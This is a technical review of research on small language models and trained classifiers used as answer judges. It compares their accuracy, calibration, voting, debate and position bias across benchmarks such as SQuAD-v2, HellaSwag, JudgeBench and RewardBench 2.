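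true accuracy = A + (1 − ρ)(1 − 2c)

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose a correction that amounts to setting c equal to A. This assumes the judge agrees with the teacher as often when the teacher is wrong as when it is right. A student that has learned the teacher's consistent mistakes will repeat more of them, while an unrelated judge may repeat fewer.

Suppose ρ is 97.5%, the classifier repeats 95% of Nemotron's mistakes, and Gemma repeats 75%. The classifier would then gain one point on Gemma through imitation alone, which is most of its lead on the familiar tasks. Its 8.2-point lead on SQuAD-v2 is too large to explain this way, so at least part of that lead is probably real.

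However, high agreement doesn't require training on Nemotron's labels, since Gemma 3 12B also reached 99.7% on ARC-Easy without it. One possible reason is that the people made mistakes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 disagreements in their sample and attributed 19% to human misreading, 17% to misreading by Nemotron, and 22% to long answers with several parts that confused Nemotron. The rest involved ambiguous answers or fine differences in meaning. By this count, Nemotron was clearly wrong on only about 1% of the sample.

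Models may also share mistakes even when none has trained on another's verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared general models with two classifier-like judges that return only probabilities. Using human labels to identify errors, they selected the ones each classifier had made with the most confidence. The general models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time for one classifier and 87% for the other, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. The judges in this study rated answers against quality criteria, many of them on graded scales, so the overlap may be smaller when there is a reference answer. Still, agreement between two models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

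### What 89.8% is worth on AIME 2024

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 36 models produced 1,080 responses, of which about 20% were correct. A program that rejected every response would score 80.2%, and BLEURT and all three sizes of JudgeLM scored 80.0% or 80.1%. The classifier scored 89.8%, which means it made about 110 errors. That is about half the 214 errors that rejecting every response would produce, but only about 23 fewer than string matching made.

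If all 110 errors were correct answers that the classifier rejected, it would have rejected half of the correct answers. If all were wrong answers that it accepted, its false positive rate would be 13%. So Youden's J, the factor by which a judge shrinks true differences between models, could be from 0.49 to 0.87.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. This average equals (J + 1)/2, where J is Youden's index, and a judge that rejects everything scores 50% on any test. The classifier would score between 74% and 94% on AIME 2024. In one of the paper's examples, 20% of the items are positive, and a judge that finds only a fifth of them and raises no false alarms has an accuracy of 84% but a balanced accuracy of 60%. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices among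 three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

The scores for individual models show a more serious weakness. On AIME 2024, the classifier scored 100% on nine models, most or all of which had solved few or no problems. It scored only 67% to 70% on the three Ministral 3 models, which had solved many more. On AIME 2025, it graded 17 of the 30 responses from Ministral 3 3B correctly. The string-matching results imply that at most ten of those responses were correct, so rejecting every response would have graded at least 20 correctly.

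Response length is a likely cause, since the experiment cut responses off at 2,048 tokens and 26 of these 30 had no readable final line. The classifier's lowest score on GPQA, 77.7%, was for OLMo 3 32B, and half of that model's responses also had no readable final line. A judge that does well on average can therefore be unreliable for the strong models whose scores matter most.

### Changing the question, the format and the models

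To see how much the classifier relies on the question, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained another version on only the response and the reference answer. Accuracy stayed at 93.9% on mathematics, but fell from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice and from 89.2% to 84.2% on context extraction. Bulian and colleagues had found that adding the question raised accuracy on short answers from 89.3% to 90.7%. In one of their examples, the question matters because "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" only if the question has already asked about teachers.

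Changing the response format had a larger effect. The main version of the classifier trained on responses that were supposed to end with "Final answer:". The table compares it with a version trained on responses written without a format instruction.

| Responses in the test | Training responses | Multiple choice | Context extraction | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted | Formatted | 97.7% | 89.2% | 93.9% |
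| Formatted | Free-form | 97.4% | 85.8% | 93.7% |
| Free-form | Formatted | 94.0% | 84.3% | 93.1% |
| Free-form | Free-form | 97.6% | 91.6% | 93.5% |

Free-form training is safer for multiple choice and mathematics, where the resulting model scores almost as well on formatted responses as one trained on them. The model's download page, artefactory's *BERTJudge*, recommends the free-form version. The main comparison used the version trained on formatted responses, so its scores only approximate the recommended model's performance.

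The classifier performed well on responses from models absent from its training data. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left 12 models from four families out of the training data and compared the results with the full version's. Most scores changed by less than a point. The largest drop was three points, for LFM-2 0.7B on context extraction. Ministral 3 3B's mathematics score rose from 81.4% to 86.5%. The two AIME tests have so few problems that a single verdict changes a model's mathematics average by two thirds of a point, which may explain part of this rise.

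### Calibrated probabilities

A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often responses are correct. For example, about 80% of the responses to which it gives 0.8 should be correct. The classifier's raw probabilities were fairly well calibrated but somewhat too extreme. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues corrected them by dividing z by 1.75 before applying the sigmoid function, which changes a raw probability of 0.95 to 0.84 and 0.99 to 0.93. The corrected probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated.

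Dividing z by a constant never moves a probability across 0.5, so the verdicts stay the same. Accuracy changed little when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues varied the cut-off widely, which means most responses received a probability near 0 or 1.

An evaluator can use these probabilities to pick out uncertain verdicts for a second check. But the probabilities are calibrated against Nemotron's labels. If the classifier has learned one of Nemotron's consistent mistakes, it can repeat that mistake with a probability near 1, and a check of uncertain verdicts will miss it.

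### English questions with objective answers

The main experiments cover only English questions with answers that are clearly right or wrong. In a preliminary test on MMLU in 12 languages, the classifier trained on English scored between 95.8% and 97.9%, and training it on another 20,000 multilingual examples raised its average by 0.7 points. Qwen3-14B had about the same average as the English-trained version. But multiple choice is an easy test of language skills, since the judge often needs only to compare letters.

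Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues leave summaries, translation, code and instruction following to future work. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing EuroBERT*, the underlying encoder supports sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, and the question, response and reference answer must all fit within that limit. If a model's reasoning made the input too long, an evaluator would have to remove some of it before grading.

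## Small general models with no training as judges

xVerify, CompassVerifier, SCI-Verifier and the 210-million-parameter classifier all learned from graded answers, so their scores mix the effect of size with the effect of training. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, left the training out. They took 16 open general models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, gave each one the reference answers and a short instruction, and counted how often its verdicts were right. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and levelled off just below 90%. Much of that ceiling probably comes from wrong labels in the test, not from the judges.

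### Sixteen judges and eight tasks

Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks, so each judge had 64,824 responses to grade. Three benchmarks are mathematical: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), GSM-Plus (altered versions of those problems) and MATH. The other five are multiple choice: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (identifying what an ambiguous pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions).

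A program, not people, labelled each response by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the reference answer. A judge's verdict counted as right if it matched the program's label.

Thirteen of the judges graded everything twice. In the first run they could write at most ten tokens, and the prompt asked for a single word, "Correct" or "Incorrect". In the second they could write up to 8,192 tokens and explained their reasoning before the verdict. The other three judges, all variants of Phi-4, took part only in the second run because they always reason at length and would use up ten tokens before reaching a verdict.

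The overall scores count every response equally, although the paper describes them as plain averages of the eight benchmarks. GSM-Plus and HellaSwag therefore make up 64% of each score.

### Accuracy by size

The table shows the five Qwen3 models. The columns for mathematics and multiple choice combine the published benchmark scores, again counting every response equally.

| Judge | All, 10 tokens | All, 8,192 tokens | Mathematics, 10 | Mathematics, 8,192 | Multiple choice, 10 | Multiple choice, 8,192 |
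|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 64.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 89.9% | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% | 96.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0% | 87.4% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% | 95.8% | 92.5% | 82.7% | 83.0% |

With ten tokens, increasing model size from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters halved the error rate, from 32% to 16%. Increasing it another eightfold, to 14 billion, lowered the error rate by only about five more points. About 68% of the responses were correct according to the program, so accepting all of them would have scored as well as the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B.

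On mathematics, performance stopped improving beyond 4 billion parameters, and the 4B model did slightly better than the two larger ones. The larger models' overall lead comes entirely from multiple choice, where the 4B model did worse than the 1.7B model.

Changing the prompt removed that lead. Laddha and colleagues tested five of the judges with six personas added to the prompt, such as a lenient teacher or an evaluator who looks only at logic. All six raised Qwen3-4B's ten-token accuracy, and the best brought it to 89.7%, just above what Qwen3-14B scored without a persona. The personas hardly affected Qwen3-14B. But the lenient teacher lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because the model began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

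Across model families, size predicts accuracy poorly. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 88.2% with ten tokens, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.5%, no better than Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen2.5-7B was about 96% accurate on mathematics but below 65% on each of the five multiple-choice benchmarks.

### Why HellaSwag scores stop at 80%

HellaSwag accounts for 61% of Qwen3-14B's errors in the ten-token run. The better judges scored only 76% to 80% on it, which Laddha and colleagues attribute to the common sense it requires. But the judge already has the letter of the correct ending, so it only has to find the letter that the response chose and compare the two.

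The scores are also suspiciously uniform. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%, whether they were given ten tokens or 8,192. Qwen3-4B and two reasoning versions of Phi-4 scored in the same range with 8,192 tokens. If common sense were the obstacle, a larger model or more reasoning should have helped. Wrong labels would produce a shared limit like this, because an accurate judge disagrees with them and is marked wrong. For that to explain these scores, about a fifth of the labels would have to be wrong.

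The other multiple-choice benchmarks have similar limits, at different levels. On ARC-Easy, no judge exceeds 88%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on several of the same benchmarks. They also used direct verdicts, but took their labels from a large language model instead of a program.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B, program's labels | Qwen3-14B, language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.9% | 99.0% |
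| MATH | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 87.9% | 98.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.9% | 99.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 84.9% | 98.9% |

The two experiments agree to within half a point on mathematics but differ by 11 to 14 points on multiple choice. The responses came from different models, and those of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues were supposed to end with a "Final answer:" line, which makes the answer easier for both a judge and a program to find. Still, it would be odd for a judge that can grade competition mathematics to misgrade one in eight multiple-choice answers from a school science test.

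The prompts suggest where the labels went wrong. For mathematics, Laddha and colleagues told the answering models to put the final answer after a marker or in a box. For multiple choice, they asked for a final answer without fixing its format. The program then tried a series of patterns to find the chosen letter, and one of its final fallbacks was to take the last A, B, C or D in the text. If a response ended "B fits best. A rider who has just fallen would not wave," the program could mistake the article "A" for the answer, while a judge would correctly read B. The paper describes this rule inconsistently. In one appendix the program searches from the end of the response, but in another it takes the first letter, which may belong to an option the response later rejects.

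Laddha and colleagues found that the program extracted an answer from more than 99.8% of the HellaSwag responses. Missing answers are therefore not the cause, but the program may still have picked the wrong letter. For the top three judges, 60% to 65% of all errors came from accepting responses that the program had labelled incorrect. Laddha and colleagues see this as a bias towards accepting, but it would also happen if the program had misread correct responses.

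Errors in HellaSwag's reference answers are a less likely cause. The program and the judge use the same reference answer, so an error in it lowers the judge's score only if the judge doesn't follow it. The benchmark does have known validity problems, which Chandak and colleagues mention, and their fine-tuned model picked the right ending 87% of the time without seeing the question. Extraction seems a more likely cause, though someone would have to read a sample of the disputed responses to be sure.

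### When ten tokens are enough

On mathematics, eight of the 13 judges tested both ways did better with ten-token verdicts than with reasoned ones. On HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA combined, eight of the 13 did better with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the type of task, not on the model's ability.

On mathematics, however, reasoning helped the smaller judges and hurt the larger ones, with almost no overlap in size. The five that gained have 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and the eight that lost have 3 to 14 billion. Some gains were large, such as 12.5 points for Qwen3-0.6B, which probably needs several steps to compare two expressions.

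Reasoning hurt the larger judges mostly on one benchmark, GSM-Plus. With reasoning, Phi-4 lost 6.7 points on GSM-Plus but less than a point on GSM8K or MATH. For Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, GSM-Plus accounts for over 90% of the overall lead that ten-token verdicts had over reasoning. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a reasoning judge follows the response's plausible steps and then accepts its wrong result.

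The labelling program may also be too strict. It treats two numbers as equal only if they differ by less than one part in a billion, so it would reject 33.3 when the reference answer is 33.33. GSM-Plus replaces many of the original numbers, sometimes with fractions, so rounding probably matters more there. A judge that allows for rounding and accepts the answer would be marked wrong. Both explanations predict more accepted answers, and we cannot tell them apart from the published scores.

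WinoGrande is the paper's main example of reasoning helping. Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% with ten tokens and 94.6% with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute the gain to the several steps it takes to resolve a pronoun. But with ten tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 93.8% and even Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.9%, so the 4B model seems to have had a particular weakness with the short prompt, which reasoning fixed. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with reasoning, falling from 91.6% to 75.5%.

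Reasoning matters more when the judge has no reference answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen3 models choose the better of two responses. Reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy by 10.5 points on average while using less than twice the computation. On the test's reasoning problems, its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1% with reasoning, but only to 85.7% when it was given a stronger model's reference answer and did not reason. Even with reasoning, the 0.6B model stayed below 50%, the score for guessing, on safety and difficult chat comparisons.

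### Votes and debates

Majority voting added little accuracy, even in the best of the ten three-judge panels that Laddha and colleagues formed from their top five judges. Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus were each right on about 89% of the responses. Their majority vote scored 89.61%, which is 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, or 39 responses out of 64,824. If the three had made their mistakes independently, two or more would have been wrong together only 3.2% of the time, and the vote would have scored 96.8%.

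The reason is that the judges' errors overlap. If each of K judges has an error rate ε and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K

A panel of K judges with correlation ρ therefore has the same variance as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about that many independent votes in its panels, and almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. In *SLMJury*, wrong labels would make the judges' errors seem to overlap more than they do, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label. Voting could not recover the score lost to those labels.

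Debate among judges lowered accuracy. Three judges first graded a response separately. If they disagreed, each one read the others' verdicts and reasoning, criticised them and revised its own, for up to five rounds. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, which differed only in how randomly they chose their words, scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy reasoning alone. The best panel of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points less than its strongest member, also Qwen3-4B.

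Laddha and colleagues found that when the three copies disagreed at first, a correct copy accepted the others' wrong arguments in 35% to 40% of cases. In panels of different models, though, two weak judges can outvote a strong one even without discussion. A vote of the same three models without debate would show how much of the loss the debate causes.

Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBoard*, got the opposite result from judges without a reference answer. On number theory problems from MATH, a debate among copies of Qwen3-14B with different reasoning instructions raised accuracy from 69% to 94%. Judges have much more to discuss without a reference because they have to work out the solution, and one may notice a step that another missed. But with Phi-4, debate lowered accuracy on the same problems from 71% to 67%.

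### Phi-4's change of rank

Phi-4 had the highest accuracy of the 16 judges on correct-or-incorrect verdicts, but ranked ninth at rating quality on MT-Bench, where each judge scored 80 two-part conversations from 1 to 5. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason at length, ranked first on MT-Bench. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the reference scores, compared with 0.21 for Phi-4. Laddha and colleagues conclude that the two tasks draw on different abilities.

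Part of this reversal comes from comparing different token budgets. Phi-4 came first with ten-token verdicts, while every judge had 8,192 tokens on MT-Bench. With 8,192 tokens for both jobs, Phi-4 ranks seventh on correctness and ninth on MT-Bench, while Phi-4-Reasoning ranks second on correctness and first on MT-Bench. Only 1.6 points separate the top seven judges on correctness.

The reference scores for MT-Bench also came from two large models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, so a high correlation shows that a judge agrees with those models, not with people. When Laddha and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 1,600 summaries, Phi-4 again ranked first, with a correlation of 0.52, and Phi-4-Reasoning ranked fourth, with 0.48. The results therefore do not show that a good judge of correctness is a poor judge of quality.

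### Comparison with larger judges

*SLMJury* asks in its subtitle whether small models can judge as well as large ones, and it concludes that reliable evaluation does not require large proprietary models. No direct comparison supports this conclusion, because no judge above 14 billion parameters graded the eight tasks and the two large models only supplied scores for MT-Bench.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who made VerifyBench-Hard, did make such a comparison. They also built an ordinary test called VerifyBench, which is unrelated to the test of the same name by Li and colleagues. It has 2,000 responses, half of them correct, and at least two people labelled each one. All the judges had the reference answer.

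| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify 3B | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 90.0% | 84.6% |

On the ordinary responses, the curve has much the same shape as in *SLMJury*, but it levels off at around 94% to 96%. Qwen3-8B matched Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o and was within two points of the best judge. These results are better evidence for small untrained judges than *SLMJury*'s, because they include large models and use human labels.

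On the hard responses, GPT-oss-120B led Qwen3-8B by 17 points. Size is not the main reason, since Qwen3-235B did no better than Qwen3-4B, and GPT-oss-20B beat both by more than 11 points. Rejecting every response would have scored 70.9% on this test, about the same as most of the Qwen3 models scored. But in later studies with other prompts, Qwen3-4B scored 80% to 90% on the same test.

The table also shows that training a small judge helps mainly on hard responses. The untrained Qwen3-4B trailed the 3B versions of xVerify and CompassVerifier by 10 and 12 points on those, but was slightly more accurate than both on the ordinary ones.

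Small untrained judges also do well on answers in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues compared judges with human graders on free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Qwen3-4B, without reasoning, agreed with a human grader nearly as often as a second human did. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen3-4B as the judge barely changed the ranking of the graded models.

These results are for English, and size may matter more in languages with less training data. *The Veln(ia)s is in the Details* (2025) tested judges on matching short answers in Latvian and Lithuanian. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B were consistently accurate with or without worked examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B were less reliable and improved with examples.

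## Judging without a reference answer

In most of the experiments so far, the judge was given the correct answer, and general models of 4 to 8 billion parameters graded ordinary responses about as well as far larger ones. Without that answer, accuracy keeps rising with model size up to roughly 14 to 30 billion parameters, and the smallest judges do no better than guessing. Training can still make a small judge grade as well as a very large general model, though mostly on data similar to its training data.

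### Why size should matter more

A simple model shows how much harder it is to judge a response without a reference answer than to compare two answers. Suppose the judge solves the question and accepts a response only if it reaches the same answer. Let s be the chance that the judge solves the question, p the chance that the response is correct, and c the chance that, when both are wrong, they have made the same mistake. If the judge's success does not depend on the response's, then

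accuracy = p·s + (1 − p)·[1 − (1 − s)·c]

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.3, a judge that solves 90% of the questions gives the right verdict 93% of the time. A judge that solves half of them is right 64% of the time, only slightly better than the 60% it would get by accepting every answer. Larger models usually solve more questions, so they should also judge better. With a reference answer, the calculation no longer depends on s, the share of questions the judge can solve.

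Real judges can do better than this formula predicts, because finding an error in a written solution is sometimes easier than solving the problem. They can also do worse if they accept a wrong solution because it is fluent. The value of c matters most when a model grades its own answers, because the model will tend to repeat its mistakes, which pushes c towards 1 and leads the model to accept wrong answers.

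To rate quality, a judge has to detect how two responses differ and determine which differences matter. A larger model may detect more differences, but it won't necessarily give them the same weight as the people whose preferences it is supposed to predict.

### JudgeBench and RewardBench 2

Two benchmarks appear in most studies of judging without a reference. JudgeBench consists of pairs of responses, one correct and one wrong, to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, so the judge cannot simply favour the style of a stronger model. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

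RewardBench 2 usually gives the judge four responses to each question, and the judge has to rate the best one highest, so random guessing scores 25%. Five of its categories work this way: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, and focus (whether a response stays on the question). In the sixth, called Ties, several responses are equally correct, and the judge should rate all of them above the wrong ones.

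A judge that scores each response separately can give two responses the same score. If the test counts ties as errors, the judge's accuracy can fall below that of random guessing.

### Qwen3 judges from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used both benchmarks to test six Qwen3 models that had not been trained as judges. For each question, a separate 8-billion-parameter model wrote a rubric (a short list of weighted criteria), and the judge scored each response against it. The rubric-writing model had been trained to produce criteria that widened the gap between the judge's scores for better and worse responses.

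| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | Factuality (RewardBench 2) | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 34.0% | 22.1% | 27.6% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 61.6% | 46.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.3% | 67.6% | 55.7% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4% | 66.5% | 57.8% | 83.0% |

Accuracy rose by 28 points on JudgeBench and 45 on RewardBench 2 as model size increased from 0.6B to 14B, then levelled off. The scores by subject imply that the JudgeBench test had 350 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The three largest judges are therefore too close to rank on that benchmark. The 8B model's dip on RewardBench 2 comes almost entirely from the Ties category.

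On JudgeBench, the two smallest judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of tied scores. A 0.6B model that could not tell the responses apart would often give them the same score.

Factuality improved by 11 points between 4B and 32B, while mathematics improved by five and safety did not improve. This fits the idea that a judge without a reference depends on what it learned in training. A small model can work through a calculation in steps, but that method won't give it an obscure fact it never learned.

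Li, Xin and colleagues trained a new rubric writer for each judge, so the table does not isolate the effect of the judge's size. In another experiment, they changed only the judge, giving the rubrics developed for the 1.7B judge to Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 43.4% to 62.3% on JudgeBench and from 46.0% to 62.4% on RewardBench 2. With rubrics from an untrained writer, the same change of judge added 11 points on JudgeBench and 14 on RewardBench 2.

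Model family mattered just as much. With the rubrics developed for the 1.7B judge, Mistral 7B scored 28.7% on RewardBench 2 and OLMo 3 7B scored 43.9%, far below the similarly sized Qwen3-8B.

The rubrics also partly replaced the missing reference answer. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the trained writer gave 80% of the weight to a criterion stating that the area must be 144, so the judge mainly had to look for that number. About 19% of the trained writer's criteria contained a specific expected value, up from 7% before training. If the 8B writer got the answer wrong, it would mislead even a judge that would otherwise have graded correctly, which may be one reason accuracy stopped rising above 14B.

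The paper also states that its rubrics beat GPT-4.1's on RewardBench 2 by a relative 25.7%, scoring 46.0% against 36.6%. Qwen3-1.7B did the scoring in both cases, so the result shows that GPT-4.1 wrote less useful rubrics for a small judge. It does not show how well GPT-4.1 itself judges compared with a small model.

### Twenty-one judges on 11,765 pairs

*JudgeProfile* covers a much wider range of sizes. Its test has 11,765 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Nine of these datasets record human preferences, two record the preferences of AI models, and six, including JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, have labels set by a benchmark. Each judge chose which of the two responses was better, even on the RewardBench 2 items, so guessing gives 50% throughout.

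The table lists ten of the 21 judges. The human preference column averages the nine datasets equally.

| Judge | Total parameters | All pairs | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 47.9% | 48.1% | 48.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 59.3% | 56.5% | 67.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 63.8% | 81.2% | 89.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 66.7% | 80.5% | 88.4% | 61.2% |
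| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 70.8% | 88.3% | 92.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 71.6% | 88.3% | 94.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 69.0% | 88.3% | 93.7% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 69.1% | 85.7% | 94.0% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7T | 69.8% | 71.4% | 89.4% | 66.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2.8T | 72.7% | 93.5% | 94.4% | 67.5% |

The 21 judges averaged about 59% for models below 10 billion parameters, 68% for those between 10 and 100 billion, 68% for those between 100 billion and a trillion, and 71% for the two above a trillion. Kimi-K3 scored highest, but only 1.1 points above Gemma 4 31B, which is about a ninetieth of its size. That gap is 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent.

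The Qwen3.5 judges got slightly worse above 27B. The two largest are mixture-of-experts models with only 10 and 17 billion active parameters, and accuracy rises at every step if the seven judges are ranked by active parameters instead of total parameters. Computation per token may matter more for judging than the knowledge that extra total parameters can store, although seven models from one family are not enough to settle this. The pairs were also screened using judgments by Qwen3.5-27B that stayed the same when the responses swapped places, which may favour that judge.

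Judges can score much higher against labels of objective correctness than against human preferences. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, Kimi-K3 reached 93.5%. No judge in the table matched human preferences more than about two thirds of the time. People disagree about which response is better, so a larger judge has little left to gain once it has learned the common preferences. In *JudgeProfile*'s small human study, seven raters agreed with one another on 62% of their comparisons, though most of the 23 cases were included because the models had disagreed on them.

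Size alone didn't guarantee a good judge of correctness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored ten points lower on JudgeBench than Qwen3.5-4B, a model about 400 times smaller. One possible cause is that the two models did different amounts of reasoning before their verdicts. Qwen3.5-4B scored only 33.7% on pairs of summaries, well below chance, but the test counted unreadable verdicts as errors, so not all of its errors reflected poor judgment. This dataset accounts for about two fifths of the gap between the 4B and 27B models.

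### Knowing the answer and sharing the taste

*JudgeProfile* also separates what a judge notices from what it values. Each judge compared every pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. A statistical model then predicted the judge's overall choice from these comparisons:

Pr(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d is +1 if the judge finds more of an attribute in response A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if the judge has no consistent view. The weights w describe how much each attribute counts, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function.

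Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, a figure that excludes the two smallest judges. They agreed much less often on attributes that require knowing the answer, with 66% agreement on the correctness of the final answer and 64% on factual accuracy, compared with 92% on harmfulness.

Fitting new weights to a dataset's labels, without changing the judge itself, raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. On JudgeBench, however, the new weights lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average, and by 15 points for Qwen3.5-4B. A small adjustment like this can match a judge's verdicts to what a group of people tends to prefer, but it cannot provide a correct answer that the judge lacks.

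Some of the gain also came from an easy pattern in the pairs from one dataset, RM-Bench, where the preferred response was always the plainer one. The new weights raised accuracy on those pairs from 65% to 94%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain falls from 5.5 to 4.0 points.

### Position bias in the smallest judges

In these attribute comparisons, the 0.8B and 2B models chose the second response 80% of the time, even after the responses were swapped. A judge that always chose the second response would pick a different winner for every pair when the order was swapped.

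Each judge made every comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and a comparison counted only if the judge chose the same response both times. The 0.8B model did so in 16.5% of comparisons and the 2B model in 10.6%. The other 19 judges ranged from 27% to 64%. Some failures occurred because the judge saw no clear difference between the responses. An evaluator can use the same check to remove position bias, but few verdicts from a judge as small as the 0.8B or 2B model would pass.

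The 2B model was less consistent than the 0.8B model even though its overall accuracy was 11 points higher. The models made their overall choices with the answers in only one order, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the inconsistency.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A judge without a reference is also useful while a model is still working on a problem, because it can pick one of several answers the model has written. This gives a practical test of the judge, whose picks can be compared with those of a much simpler method, choosing the answer that occurs most often.

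In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500 (500 problems selected from MATH). Each model wrote eight solutions per question and then selected one as the most likely to be correct. Mirzaei compared this choice with a majority vote over the same eight solutions. The table also gives the accuracy of a single random solution, estimated from a separate set of 16 per question.

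| Model | Benchmark | One random solution | Model's own choice | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

No model beat the vote. The vote was 5 to 17 points more accurate than the 1.5B and 3B models, whose choices were about as accurate as picking a solution at random. At 7B the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Mirzaei describes the gap as shrinking steadily with size, but on MATH-500 it grew from 11 points at 1.5B to 17 at 3B before almost disappearing at 7B.

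Position bias explains part of the smallest model's failure. It picked the first of the eight solutions about three quarters of the time. It also failed to recognise any of its own mistakes. In another part of the experiment, where it had to say whether its answer was correct and try again if not, it called its answer correct on all 300 questions, although 26% of its GSM8K answers and 54% of its MATH-500 answers were wrong.

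The experiment used one prompt for choosing among solutions, and each model judged only its own. A prompt asking for a separate score for each solution might have worked better, as might a larger judge choosing among a small model's solutions.

### When a vote fails and a larger judge doesn't help

Voting works only if correct solutions agree on one answer. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about cause and effect, where correct solutions often differ. To estimate how one variable affects another from observational data, a researcher has to adjust for other variables that influence both. Several sets of variables may suffice, and a question may ask for any one of them.

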